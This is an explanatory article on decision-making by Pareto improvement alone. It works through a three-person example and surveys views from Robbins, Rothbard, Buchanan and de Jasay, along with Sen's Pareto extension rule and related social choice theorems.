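# Deciding only by Pareto improvement, and the choices the Pareto ordering leaves unranked

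## What the Pareto comparison ranks and what it leaves unranked

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer, economist and sociologist. The concept is a basic tool of welfare economics, which judges policies by their effects on people's wellbeing, and of social choice theory, which studies how a group can combine many individual rankings into one. Someone who judges changes this way never has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, but cannot rank a great many changes, because most significant proposals hurt somebody.

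### Dominance, improvement and optimality

Option x *Pareto dominates* option y if nobody is worse off under x than under y and at least one person is better off. A *Pareto improvement* is a move from the status quo, the state that continues if the group changes nothing, to an option that dominates it. An option is *Pareto optimal*, or efficient, if no feasible option dominates it.

The word "optimal" suggests more than the definition requires. If one person owns all the bread in a village and enjoys every loaf, any redistribution makes that person worse off, so the existing distribution is Pareto optimal however hungry the neighbors are. Any finite set of options contains at least one Pareto optimal option, and usually several. *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (Ehrgott, 2012) traces the phrase to a 1950 book by the economist Ian Little, who wrote Pareto "optimum" with quotation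 marks around the noun. Using a database of 10,000 publications, *Pareto-Optimality or Pareto-Efficiency* (Berthonnet and Delclite, 2015) found that "efficiency" gradually replaced "optimality" from the 1970s on, and interpreted this as a sign that economists wanted their analysis to look descriptive and not like a value judgment.

*Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark 1984) defines two versions of the Pareto principle. The weak Pareto principle ranks x above y when every person strictly prefers x. The strong Pareto principle ranks x above y when everyone finds x at least as good and someone strictly prefers it. The names can be confusing, because they describe how much each principle commits its holder to. The weak principle ranks x above y only if everyone gains, so one indifferent person in a population of a million is enough to prevent the ranking. Dominance, as defined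 above, is the strong version.

Weymark also separates the strong Pareto *principle* from the strong Pareto *rule*. The principle is a condition that a ranking can meet while relying on other considerations too. Utilitarianism, which ranks options by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, meets it because raising one person's wellbeing without lowering anyone else's raises the sum. The rule relies on no other considerations. It ranks x at least as high as y if and only if every person finds x at least as good, and it leaves all other pairs unranked. Hardly anyone objects to the principle. Boadway and Bruce (1984) see the difficulty in relying on the principle alone, because the resulting ordering is incomplete. A group that acts only on such an ordering, adopting a change if it is a Pareto improvement and otherwise keeping the status quo, applies what one can call a *Pareto filter*.

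### Three people and four options

Take a group of three, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and write their levels of wellbeing in that order, with higher numbers for better lives. The status quo and the three alternatives are:

- q = (4, 4, 4), the status quo
- r = (6, 4, 4)
- s = (9, 9, 3)
- t = (4, 6, 5)

Four options make six pairs.

| Pair | Better off under the first | Better off under the second | Result |
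|---|---|---|---|
| r and q | Ana | nobody | r dominates q |
| t and q | Ben, Cleo | nobody | t dominates q |
| s and q | Ana, Ben | Cleo | unranked |
| r and s | Cleo | Ana, Ben | unranked |
| r and t | Ana | Ben, Cleo | unranked |
| s and t | Ana, Ben | Cleo | unranked |

The comparison therefore ranks two of the six pairs, both of which include the status quo. The weak principle would rank none, because Ben and Cleo gain nothing from r, and Ana gains nothing from t.

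A Pareto filter lets the group move from q to r or from q to t, but gives no reason to pick one over the other. It blocks the move to s because Cleo would lose 1, even though Ana and Ben would each gain 5. Any loss is enough to block a move, however small it is and however much the others gain, so the filter would also block (9, 9, 3.99) and (900, 900, 3).

Yet s is Pareto optimal, because every other option on the list leaves Ana and Ben with less and so none dominates it. The options r and t are also optimal, and only q is not. A proof that some arrangement is Pareto optimal therefore does not show that moving to it from the current one would be a Pareto improvement.

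### Unranked is different from equally good

Three properties of a ranking's "at least as good as" relation matter here, and all three appear in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016). A ranking is *reflexive* if every option is at least as good as itself. It is *transitive* if x ranks at least as high as z whenever x ranks at least as high as some option y that itself ranks at least as high as z. It is *complete* if, for any two different options, at least one is at least as good as the other.

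The strong Pareto rule is trivially reflexive. It is also transitive because each person's preferences are transitive. If everyone finds x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then everyone finds x at least as good as z. The rule is incomplete whenever two people rank two options in opposite orders. Weymark calls a ranking that is reflexive and transitive but possibly incomplete a *quasi-ordering*.

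Two options are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and unranked if neither is at least as good as the other. People confuse the two cases because in both, neither option is better. But a slight improvement to one option breaks a tie, while it may well leave an unranked pair unranked.

In the example, s is unranked against both q and r. If "unranked" meant "equally good", s would be exactly as good as each of them, and by transitivity q and r would be equally good. But r dominates q, so either the unranked pairs are not ties or being equally good is not transitive.

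Philosophers call this pattern the small improvement argument and apply it to values in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts a common example from Joseph Raz. A successful career as a lawyer seems neither better nor worse than one as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one, so the original two careers were not equally good. Some critics reply that one career really is better, or that the two really are equal, and that we lack the knowledge to tell. Others, including John Broome, attribute the pattern to vagueness in the word "better". Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they stand in a fourth positive relation, being "on a par".

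None of these replies closes the gaps in the table above, because those gaps follow from the definition of the rule. The replies do bear on whether overall betterness also has gaps, or whether s is in fact better or worse than q and the Pareto rule is too coarse to register it. The rule's incompleteness is not evidence either way. *Pareto for the People* (Lederman 2025) reports joint work with Jeremy Goodman, which argues that overall betterness does have gaps because, for some pairs of possible situations, neither is at least as good as the other. The argument's assumptions allow every individual's levels of wellbeing to be completely ranked. If they are right, gaps can arise between people even when there are none within any one life.

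It is not obvious that a ranking should be complete. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, hard to accept even as an ideal. He had individuals in mind, and Duddy and Piggins think the case against completeness is, if anything, stronger for groups.

Dominance has to be defined carefully when some of a person's possible lives are unranked against each other. "Nobody is worse off" and "everyone is at least as well off" are equivalent when wellbeing is a number, as in q, r, s and t, but not when lives can be unranked, as with Raz's careers. Suppose Ana's life is slightly better in option x than in y, and her life in z is so different that it is unranked against both. Ben's life is slightly better in y than in z, and his life in x is unranked against both. Cleo's life is slightly better in z than in x, and her life in y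 is unranked against both. If dominance requires only that someone gains and nobody is worse off, then x beats y because Ana gains, y beats z because Ben gains, and z beats x because Cleo gains, so the ranking is circular. Requiring everyone to be at least as well off avoids the circle, because a life is not at least as good as one it is unranked against.

### Interpersonal comparison

Most people who look at s want to say that two gains of 5 outweigh a loss of 1. That is an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgment that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. It assumes that a unit on Ana's scale measures the same amount of wellbeing as a unit on Cleo's.

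The Pareto comparison needs no such assumption. If we multiply all of Cleo's numbers by 100 and leave the others alone, the options become q = (4, 4, 400), r = (6, 4, 400), s = (9, 9, 300) and t = (4, 6, 500). Every row of the table stays the same, because Cleo still does best under t and worst under s. But the ranking by total wellbeing changes. On the original numbers, s has the highest total, 21 against 12 for q, the status quo. After the change, s has the lowest, 318 against 408 for q. Anyone who adds up wellbeing therefore has to defend a choice of units, while someone who checks only for dominance can use any scale that keeps each person's own options in the right order.

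The idea appealed to economists because it requires little information, but Pareto reached it gradually. Mornati (2013) traces his drafts in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*. Pareto wanted to prove that free competition serves society best, and in his first demonstration, in 1894, he added up the satisfactions of different people. (He called satisfaction "ophelimity", meaning the power of a thing to meet someone's desire.) Two colleagues, Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone, objected that these satisfactions are of different kinds and cannot be added together.

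Pareto's repair starts with λ, a person's gain or loss from a small change, measured in quantities of some one good, and φ, the satisfaction that person gets from a bit more of that good. The change in satisfaction is λ × φ. The unit of φ differs from person to person, so the products are not comparable. But φ is always positive, so the sign of λ alone shows whether a person gains or loses. If every λ is positive, everyone gains. If the signs are mixed, some gain and some lose, and Pareto could say only that the gainers would be able to compensate the losers if the λs add up to more than zero.

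Pareto's *Manual of Political Economy* (1906) defines a society as being at its maximum when any small move away from its position benefits some members and harms others, and later writers adopted this definition. The result did not support the cause he had started from. Mornati notes that Pareto eventually conceded that pure economics cannot tell whether private property with free competition or a collectivist economy is the better way to reach such a maximum. In his sociology, however, he allowed individuals and governments to put weights on different people's gains and losses, on the ground that they do so anyway.

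The idea had only moderate influence while Pareto lived. Economists adopted it in the 1930s, for reasons Suzumura (2001) explains in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on social choice. Welfare economics in the style of Arthur Pigou, the leading figure of the 1920s, had assumed that the utilities of different people can be added and subtracted. Lionel Robbins then argued that such comparisons have no objective validity, and by the end of the decade many economists were looking for foundations that didn't require them. They turned first to Pareto's criterion.

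Economists soon saw the limits of the Pareto criterion. Suzumura observes that almost every economic policy favors some people at the expense of others, so the criterion on its own has next to no important application. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, reported in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) that Abram Bergson, Oskar Lange and Paul Samuelson had all argued that this weaker notion of an optimum cannot guide social policy. Arrow could not return to Pigou's approach, because he also held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

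### Five responses

One response is to accept the gaps and keep the status quo unless another option Pareto-dominates it, so Ana, Ben and Cleo may move from q to r or t but never to s. Amartya Sen's Pareto extension rule instead counts every unranked pair as a tie. Under a third approach, s passes a compensation test if Ana and Ben could fully compensate Cleo for her loss and still be better off, whether or not they pay. A stricter view requires them to pay, and if the payment covers Cleo's loss and still leaves them better off, the move and the payment together are a Pareto improvement. Some economists and philosophers allow interpersonal comparisons and ask whether Ana and Ben's gains matter more than Cleo's loss.

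## The case for acting only when nobody loses

A group that applies a Pareto filter considers proposals one at a time and adopts a proposal only if it is a Pareto improvement. People also use the same comparison in a weaker way, to remove dominated options from a list before choosing among the rest by some other method. From the list q, r, s and t, the weaker use removes only q. A group that then chooses by total wellbeing picks s, which the filter forbids. Almost anyone who wants people's lives to go well can accept the weaker use, but supporters of the filter also have to explain why a group should stay where it is whenever some people would gain and others would lose.

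### Comparing satisfactions as a value judgment

In the early twentieth century, many economists argued for redistribution from the principle of diminishing marginal utility, which holds that the more of something a person has, the less they value another unit of it. They reasoned that a rich person should value an extra pound less than a poor person does, so moving a pound from the rich person to the poor one should raise total satisfaction, provided production does not fall. The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) rejected this inference in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He argued that the principle describes how a single person ranks alternatives, and so cannot show how that person's satisfaction compares with anyone else's.

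Robbins argued that no evidence can settle a disagreement about how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask A or watch what A does. But if they disagree about how A's satisfaction from an income of £1,000 compares with B's from twice as much, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction and neither can look into the other's mind. A blood test wouldn't help either, because it would measure only their blood. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilization who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. We could not prove him wrong or prove ourselves right. Robbins concluded that such comparisons are value judgments, which have no place in a science of facts.

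Even if Robbins was right about this, it doesn't follow that a group should act only when nobody loses, and he did not think it did. In the preface to his second edition (1935), he objected that critics had misread him as wanting economists to stay out of public affairs. He quoted his earlier remark that botany is not aesthetics, but botanists may still have views on the layout of gardens. He also accepted that citizens acting together may set aims that interfere drastically with individual choice, and that economics cannot show those aims to be good or bad.

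Robbins returned to the subject in 1938 in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reply to the economist Roy Harrod, and stressed that their differences mattered little in practice. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the reply at length. Robbins described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and found it "morally revolting", in most cases, for political calculations not to treat people as equals. He wanted economists who conclude that a policy raises social welfare to say openly that they are assuming people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. In his view, this assumption comes from ethics, and economists should work out its consequences.

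Robbins's argument therefore restricts what economists may claim as scientists but leaves governments free to act. He held that even a proven increase in total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to bring it about, because no "ought" follows from an "is". By the same reasoning, the fact that nobody loses from a change does not show that a group ought to adopt it, let alone that it ought to reject every other change. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, concludes that Robbins's separation of the two fields clashed with the basic assumptions of the "new welfare economics", the school that tried to do without interpersonal comparisons.

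The American economist Murray Rothbard went further in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), arguing that "equal capacity for satisfaction" is not a usable ethical assumption, because equality requires a unit and satisfaction has none. If he is right, Robbins's "if" clause is meaningless, and neither citizens nor economists can rely on it. But it is then also meaningless to say that Cleo's loss outweighs what Ana and Ben would gain, so the case for staying at q has to rest on something else.

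### Agreement as evidence

The American economist James Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in 1986, looked for that support in consent. In *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy* (1959), he described how an economist could advise a government without judging its citizens' aims. According to a summary by Students For Liberty (2024), a libertarian student organization, the economist offers a policy as a hypothesis that everyone could gain from it, and includes an estimate of full compensation for anyone it would otherwise hurt. The people concerned then test the hypothesis by agreeing or refusing. Boettke (2013) writes in *Peter Boettke's second comment on Brennan et al* that reforms fail if they don't produce a consensus.

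Buchanan thus asks each person whether they agree to a change instead of checking how it would affect them. This helps because outsiders seldom know how a change would affect everybody. The legal scholar Bruce Chapman, in *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency in Economic Analysis of Law*, notes that when all agree to a change, economists generally infer that each person expects to be no worse off. He gives the example of someone cold and hungry who trades a warm jacket for food with someone who is neither. Both gain in their own judgment, although the jacket may well have mattered more to the person who gave it up than to the person who received it. The Pareto comparison needs only evidence about each person separately, which consent provides.

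Refusal is weaker evidence that a change would hurt someone than consent is that it wouldn't, because a person who would gain may still hold out for a larger payment. Rothbard saw a similar weakness in compensation schemes: people who can collect money by reporting a loss have a reason to report one, and a single person who claims that no sum could make up for hurt feelings would defeat the scheme. Bargaining can also fail when everyone is honest. Chapman describes a factory that would happily buy bottled water for the households downstream in return for polluting their stream, and the households would accept. But the factory may find it too expensive to identify them all, bargain with each one and enforce the terms, so the group misses a Pareto improvement.

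Buchanan allowed for some of this by accepting near-unanimity. According to Econlib's biography, he and Gordon Tullock later showed that full unanimity is unworkable and considered a "workable unanimity" instead. But the last few objectors may be the ones who would really lose, so a rule that overrides them no longer protects everyone.

Buchanan also separated the choice of a constitution from the decisions people make under it. Unanimity is easier to reach on general rules, because people cannot foresee whom the rules will favor. The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay rejected this solution. According to Lemieux's *Princess Mathilde and the Immorality of Politics*, de Jasay thought that choosing a decision rule amounts to choosing its probable outcomes, so anyone who expects to lose from them will refuse the rule too.

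### Losses that choices do not reveal

Rothbard relied on what he called demonstrated preference, the preference a person reveals by choosing. Someone who spends an hour at a concert instead of a movie has shown which of the two they ranked higher at that moment. Rothbard did not trust what people say about their preferences, in a questionnaire for example, because they may lie, and may value things differently when they only have to talk about them.

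Rothbard combined this with the Pareto comparison, which he called the Unanimity Rule. Two people who trade voluntarily must each expect to benefit, so he inferred that free exchange always raises social utility. When a government forbids a trade, both would-be traders are worse off, the officials who impose the ban presumably gain, and nobody can add up the gains and losses. Taxes are forced exchanges too, and they pay for everything a government does, so he concluded that no act of government can increase social utility.

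Envy is a problem for the first half of this argument. The economist Melvin Reder had complained that once we take envy into account, we cannot say that welfare rises even when everyone has more of everything. Rothbard chose to ignore envy, arguing that an envious man does not act on his feelings about other people's trades and that his complaints might be a joke or a lie. He dismissed envy of this sort as "pure moonshine" in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*.

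But the same reasoning excludes much more than envy. Suppose C used to do business with A, and A now signs a contract with C's competitor B. C loses income, but since C took no part in the new contract, nothing in it demonstrates that loss. Rothbard's conclusion holds only if "nobody loses" means that no party to the exchange loses, which is a far weaker condition than the one that makes the filter attractive.

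Chapman shows how badly a series of such contracts can turn out. A and B sign the first at C's expense, A and C sign the second at B's expense, and B and C sign the third at A's expense. Their preferences over the four resulting situations might be these:

| Person | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | after contract 2 | after contract 1 | start | after contract 3 |
| B | after contract 1 | start | after contract 3 | after contract 2 |
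| C | start | after contract 3 | after contract 2 | after contract 1 |

Both signatories gain from each contract, but all three people prefer the starting situation to the one after contract 3, so a series of voluntary exchanges has left everyone worse off.

Rothbard could have replied with a point he made in a passage on cartels, that people's values may change over time, so no observer can compare social utility in one period with social utility in the next. On that view, Chapman could not compare the end of the series with its start, but neither could Rothbard claim that years of free exchange had left people better off. Fegley and Israel (2024) defend Rothbard's two conclusions against Wysocki and Dominiak (2023), who argued that both are false.

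One of Rothbard's own examples is awkward for anyone who relies on the Pareto comparison alone. He imagined two changes that each benefit 99 percent of people and hurt 1 percent. The first enslaves the 1 percent, and the second ends a government subsidy to them. He wanted to show that adding up utilities misses a moral difference between the two. A rule of acting only when nobody loses misses it too, since it blocks both changes for the same reason. It would even block abolishing the taxes that Rothbard opposed, because people who live on the revenue would lose.

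### From doubt to inaction

De Jasay, a self-described classical liberal and anarchist, gave the most direct argument for doing nothing. In *The State* (1985), quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016), he called it a "conceptual absurdity" to add one person's contentment to another's joy. In another passage, quoted by Econlib, he argued that a state that claims a net gain from helping one group at another's expense has merely chosen to favor the first group. In *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* he concluded that a change with both winners and losers "must leave us agnostic about its goodness".

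Agnosticism alone gives no reason to prefer q to s. De Jasay supplied one with a principle that Lemieux quotes from *Against Politics* (1997): "In case of doubt, abstain." Under this principle, political authorities are not justified in harming some people, or risking harm to them, to benefit others. De Jasay knew that this would "compress politics to the vanishing point". Lemieux grants that the principle is a value judgment, though de Jasay thought it "demands far less of our moral credulity" than rival principles. De Jasay's case for the filter is stronger than the other three because it includes a reason for inaction, but that reason also makes it depend on ethics.

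De Jasay illustrated his view with a dam that would supply electricity to nearby towns but flood farmers' fields in a valley. If the dam is worth building, he asked, why hasn't an entrepreneur already bought the land and sold the power? Contracts would leave every party at least as well off as before, and he argued that anyone who wants the state to step in should explain why the obstacles to a private deal would not hinder the state too. This is a fair challenge, and Chapman's factory partly answers it. A court can skip the bargaining by allowing the pollution, but then the households pay for their own bottled water and are worse off. De Jasay's contracts, though, don't protect people who aren't party to them, such as a coal merchant who used to supply the towns and could lose a living.

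Abstaining also hurts people. If nobody builds the dam, the farmers keep their fields but the towns go without the power. Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, treat failing to take a beneficial joint action as failing to remove a cost. De Jasay's supporters can reply that making someone worse off is more serious than failing to make someone better off. Many people would agree up to a point, but the filter requires them to accept that no benefit can justify any loss. It also requires them to accept the status quo as a fair starting point. Under the filter, a group that starts with slavery could not free the slaves if the owners would lose.

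### Keeping Cleo at 4

Suppose the group is at q = (4, 4, 4) and the only proposal is s = (9, 9, 3). Anyone who applies the filter must reject s, but they cannot justify this by saying that s is worse, because the Pareto comparison leaves the two unranked. They also cannot say that Cleo's loss matters more than the others' gains, since that would be an interpersonal comparison. If the group had started at s, the filter would have kept it there, because Ana and Ben would lose by returning to q.

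Robbins could support s as a citizen, as long as he admitted he was assuming that people are equally capable of satisfaction. Buchanan would have Ana and Ben offer Cleo compensation and see whether she accepts. Adding compensation would turn s into a different proposal. Rothbard would object if a government imposed s, but not if Ana and Ben brought it about by trading with each other and Cleo merely lost customers. De Jasay's principle forbids any authority to impose s on Cleo.

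## Treating unranked options as ties, or leaving them unranked

The Pareto comparison does not rank q against s. In 1969 the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen examined the simplest way to complete the ranking, which is to call the two options equally good. The alternative is to leave them unranked and work out what a group may reasonably choose from an incomplete ranking. Neither approach gives the status quo priority, so both would allow the move to s that a Pareto filter blocks.

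### The Pareto extension rule

A *collective choice rule* turns everyone's individual rankings into a social ranking. It is a *social decision function* if, under the social ranking, every finite list of options has a best option, meaning one at least as good as every other on the list. The social ranking must therefore be complete, and its strict preferences must not run in a circle, as when x is better than y, y is better than z and z is better than x. It does not have to be fully transitive.

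Sen's *Pareto extension rule* is a social decision function with a very short definition: x is socially at least as good as y if and only if y does not Pareto dominate x. Weymark spells out the same condition person by person. Write x Rᵢ y if person i finds x at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y if person i strictly prefers x. Then x is socially at least as good as y when

x Pᵢ y for at least one person i, or x Rᵢ y for every person i.

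So x is better than y if x dominates y, and the two options tie if neither dominates the other.

If unranked options are treated as ties, the ties may not be transitive. Suppose person 1 ranks z first, then x, then y, while person 2 ranks x first, then y, then z. They disagree about x and z, and about y and z, so z ties with both x and y. If ties were transitive, x and y would also tie, but x is socially better than y because both people prefer it.

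Strict preference is still transitive under the rule, because if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. A ranking is called *quasi-transitive* if its strict preferences are transitive, whether or not its ties are.

For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the rule turns the four unranked pairs into ties. If all four options are available, the group may choose r, s or t. If only q and s are available, it may choose either one, so the rule allows moves from q to s and from s to q.

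### Sen's theorem

Kenneth Arrow had proved in the early 1950s that very few rules can produce a complete and transitive social ranking. His theorem assumes a finite number of people and at least three options. If such a rule accepts every combination of individual rankings, satisfies the weak Pareto principle and ranks each pair of options without regard to other options, then one person is a dictator, meaning that the social ranking places x above y whenever that person strictly prefers x to y.

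Sen relaxed one of Arrow's requirements, asking for strict preference to be transitive but not ties. He proved that the Pareto extension rule is then the only rule that satisfies all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule produces a social ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings, however sharply people disagree. Each individual ranking must itself be complete and transitive.
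- *Strong Pareto principle.* An option ranks above any option it dominates, and two options tie if everyone is indifferent between them.
- *Anonymity.* If two people exchange their rankings, the social ranking stays the same.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- *Complete and quasi-transitive social preference.* The social ranking covers every pair, and its strict preferences are transitive.

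Familiar rules each violate at least one of the conditions. Dictatorship violates anonymity. The Borda count, which adds up the positions an option takes in people's rankings, violates independence, because moving a third option up or down can change which of x and y comes out ahead. Majority rule satisfies the first four conditions but not the last. If three people rank the options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

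Independence also excludes information about strength of preference. Ben's ranking of s above q counts the same whether he would gain 5 or 500. This is a large part of why so few rules satisfy the axioms.

### How the axioms give everyone a veto

Weymark's short proof of Sen's theorem relies on an earlier result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Frederic Schick had proposed to escape Arrow's theorem by allowing intransitive ties, and Gibbard wrote a reply in 1969 that appeared in print 45 years later. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, showed that Arrow's other conditions then produce what he called a "liberum veto oligarchy". This is a single group that gets its way whenever its members agree, while any disagreement among them results in a tie. (The liberum veto was the right of any one deputy in the old Polish-Lithuanian parliament to stop a measure.)

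The proof begins with *decisive* groups. A group is decisive if the social ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do, for every pair of options. By the Pareto principle, all the people together are decisive. Since their number is finite, there must be a decisive group that contains no smaller one. Suppose that Ana and Ben form this group and Cleo is outside it, and that Ana prefers x to y while Ben prefers y to x. Independence allows us to add a third option, w, anywhere in their rankings without affecting the social ranking of x and y:

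| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | x | w | y |
| Ben | y | x | w |
| Cleo | w | y | x |

Ana and Ben both prefer x to w, so the social ranking puts x above w. If it also put y above x, as Ben does, then y would be above w, because strict preference is transitive. But only Ben prefers y to w. Sen's "field expansion lemma" shows that if a group prevails against everyone else on one pair, it is decisive on every pair. Ben alone would then be decisive, which contradicts the assumption that Ana and Ben's group contains no smaller decisive group.

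So the social ranking cannot put y above x, and Ana has a veto. The argument does not depend on how Cleo ranks x and y. Ben also has a veto, by the same argument with his and Ana's roles exchanged. Since the ranking must be complete, x and y tie.

Anonymity rules out special powers for Ana and Ben, so the group with vetoes must include everybody. Two options therefore tie whenever any two people disagree about how to rank them. The strong Pareto principle settles the pairs on which nobody disagrees, and the result is the Pareto extension rule.

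The same table leads to Arrow's theorem if ties have to be transitive as well. A complete ranking must either put y above w or make w at least as good as y. If y is above w, Ben has prevailed alone, so he is decisive. If w is at least as good as y, then x is above y, because x is above w. Only Ana prefers x to y, so she is decisive. One person therefore dictates in either case. If ties need not be transitive, y can tie with both x and w even though x is above w, and neither Ana nor Ben has to be decisive alone.

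### Everything undominated is a best choice

Under the Pareto extension rule, an option is at least as good as every other on a list if and only if none of them dominates it, meaning that it is Pareto optimal. The rule therefore selects every Pareto optimal option, which can be almost the entire list in a large group with varied preferences.

Kelly (2019), in *Characterization of the Pareto Social Choice Correspondence*, looked for conditions that single out this way of choosing, assuming that nobody is indifferent between two options. One condition, "tops-in", requires the selection to include each person's favorite option. If one person in a million ranks an option first, it must be selected even if the other 999,999 rank it last. When there are only two options, tops-in and the exclusion of dominated options are enough to characterize the rule, but with more options, further conditions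 are needed. Kelly thinks the rule often selects too many options, so any set of conditions that singles it out must include some undesirable ones.

One advantage of selecting so many options is that people gain little by lying about their preferences. By a test Kelly proposed in 1977, a lie benefits the liar only if they find every option selected after the lie at least as good as every option selected before it, and at least one option selected after it strictly better than at least one selected before. Under the Pareto rule, no lie passes this test, even if some people are indifferent between options.

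Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, found that other rules also have to be indecisive to avoid rewarding this kind of lie. Their result covers rules that depend only on how many voters prefer each option to each other option, and it allows voters to be indifferent between options. If such a rule never selects a dominated option and never rewards this kind of lie, its selection always includes at least one of each voter's favorites.

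### Keeping the gaps

Weymark reversed Sen's exchange. He dropped completeness, required full transitivity and kept the other four conditions. The only rule that satisfies these requirements is the plain Pareto rule, which leaves two options unranked whenever one person prefers the first and another prefers the second.

The table with w also shows why x and y are no longer tied but unranked. Suppose the social ranking made y at least as good as x. Since x is above w, full transitivity would put y above w, and Ben would again be decisive alone. So y is not at least as good as x, and exchanging Ana's and Ben's roles shows that x is not at least as good as y.

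Sen's rule and Weymark's agree on every strict preference, because both rank x above y exactly when x dominates y. They therefore leave the same options undominated. They also distribute power in the same way. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, studied which groups can be decisive when completeness is not required, and found the same structure whether strict preference alone is transitive or the whole ranking is. In both cases, the members shared by any two decisive groups also form a decisive group. With a finite population, repeatedly taking these overlaps leaves only the oligarchy. Adding completeness to quasi-transitivity does not change this structure, so anyone who could impose or block a ranking can still do so when unranked options are treated as ties.

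Weymark points out a trade-off between sharing power and ranking many pairs. A dictator leaves very little unranked. As more people get a veto, more pairs go unranked, and the Pareto rule is the extreme case in which everyone has a veto.

### Choosing without a best option

A group with an incomplete ranking may have no best option, because a best option must be comparable with every other. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that the group doesn't need one. He distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which no other option beats. If x and y are the only options and neither is ranked against the other, both are maximal and neither is optimal. Sen thinks a person who has reasoned as far as possible may choose any maximal option.

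Sen's example is Ashraf, who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After careful thought, Ashraf might conclude that neither loss is worse and that they are not equally bad. He can still see that either loss would be better than the destruction of all Iraq, so he has good reason to avoid that outcome. He may reasonably prevent either attack, but Sen concedes that Ashraf cannot decide which one by reasoning alone.

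Sen also distinguishes *tentative* incompleteness, which more information or reflection might remove, from *assertive* incompleteness, which remains after all the reasoning. Even tentative incompleteness matters if a decision is due now. Sen retells the story of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it could not work out which of two haystacks was better. Either haystack was better than starving, so the donkey had good reason to eat from one of them.

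This is a useful answer to de Jasay's advice to abstain in case of doubt, but not in every case. If r and t are both available, the group is in the donkey's position. Both options beat q, so staying at q is a mistake even if nobody can rank r against t. If the only alternative to q is s, staying at q is itself a maximal choice. Under Sen's argument, the group may then choose s, but s isn't recommended, and Cleo doesn't have the protection that the filter would give her.

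The usefulness of partial rankings is not a reason to stop at the Pareto ordering. Sen's favorite example of a useful partial ranking is the abolition of slavery, on which Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could agree despite different ideas of a perfect society. The Pareto comparison does not rank abolition above slavery, because slave owners lose. Smith and Wollstonecraft agreed in their moral judgments, which could draw on far more than whether anybody would be worse off. Someone willing to use other considerations, such as a partial comparison of people's gains and losses, may therefore be able to fill gaps in the Pareto ordering.

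### Letting a large majority prevail

In *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules* (2006), Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura allow the social ranking to be incomplete and require only that it be *consistent*, a condition weaker than transitivity that Suzumura introduced in 1976. A ranking is consistent if, whenever each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last option is not strictly better than the first.

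They also replaced independence with *neutrality*, a stronger condition that requires the rule to treat all pairs of options alike. If a certain pattern of support for x over y puts x above y, the same pattern of support for z over w must put z above w.

These conditions allow some people to outvote others. Let m be the number of options, w the number of people who prefer x to y, and l the number who prefer y to x. A rule may rank x above y despite the opposition if

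w > (m − 1) × l.

With three options, the supporters must outnumber the opponents by more than two to one. If 1,000 people all take a side, the smallest majorities that can prevail are:

| Options | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 667 | 333 |
| 4 | 751 | 249 |
| 10 | 901 | 99 |
| 100 | 991 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The limit comes from the same kind of circle that majority rule can produce. In the three-person example above, each link of the circle has two supporters and one opponent, so letting two people override one would reproduce it. With m options and m people, similar rankings produce a circle in which every link has m − 1 supporters and one opponent, so requiring a ratio of m − 1 to one does not rule out circles.

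Any higher ratio rules out circles. Suppose that x is ranked above y and y above z, each against at most l opponents, and that z is ranked above x against exactly l. Anyone who prefers z to x must also prefer z to y or y to x, and so opposes at least one of the other two rankings. At most 2l people can do that, but ranking z above x requires more than 2l supporters, so the circle is impossible. The same argument works for longer circles.

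If there are at least as many options as people, not even one opponent can be allowed, and only the Pareto rule remains. Ana, Ben and Cleo are three people with four options, so the theorem gives them no rule besides the Pareto rule. Bossert and Suzumura had elections in mind, where there are many voters and few candidates. The theorem is often less useful for policies, because a tax rate or a subsidy can take many values and each value is a separate option.

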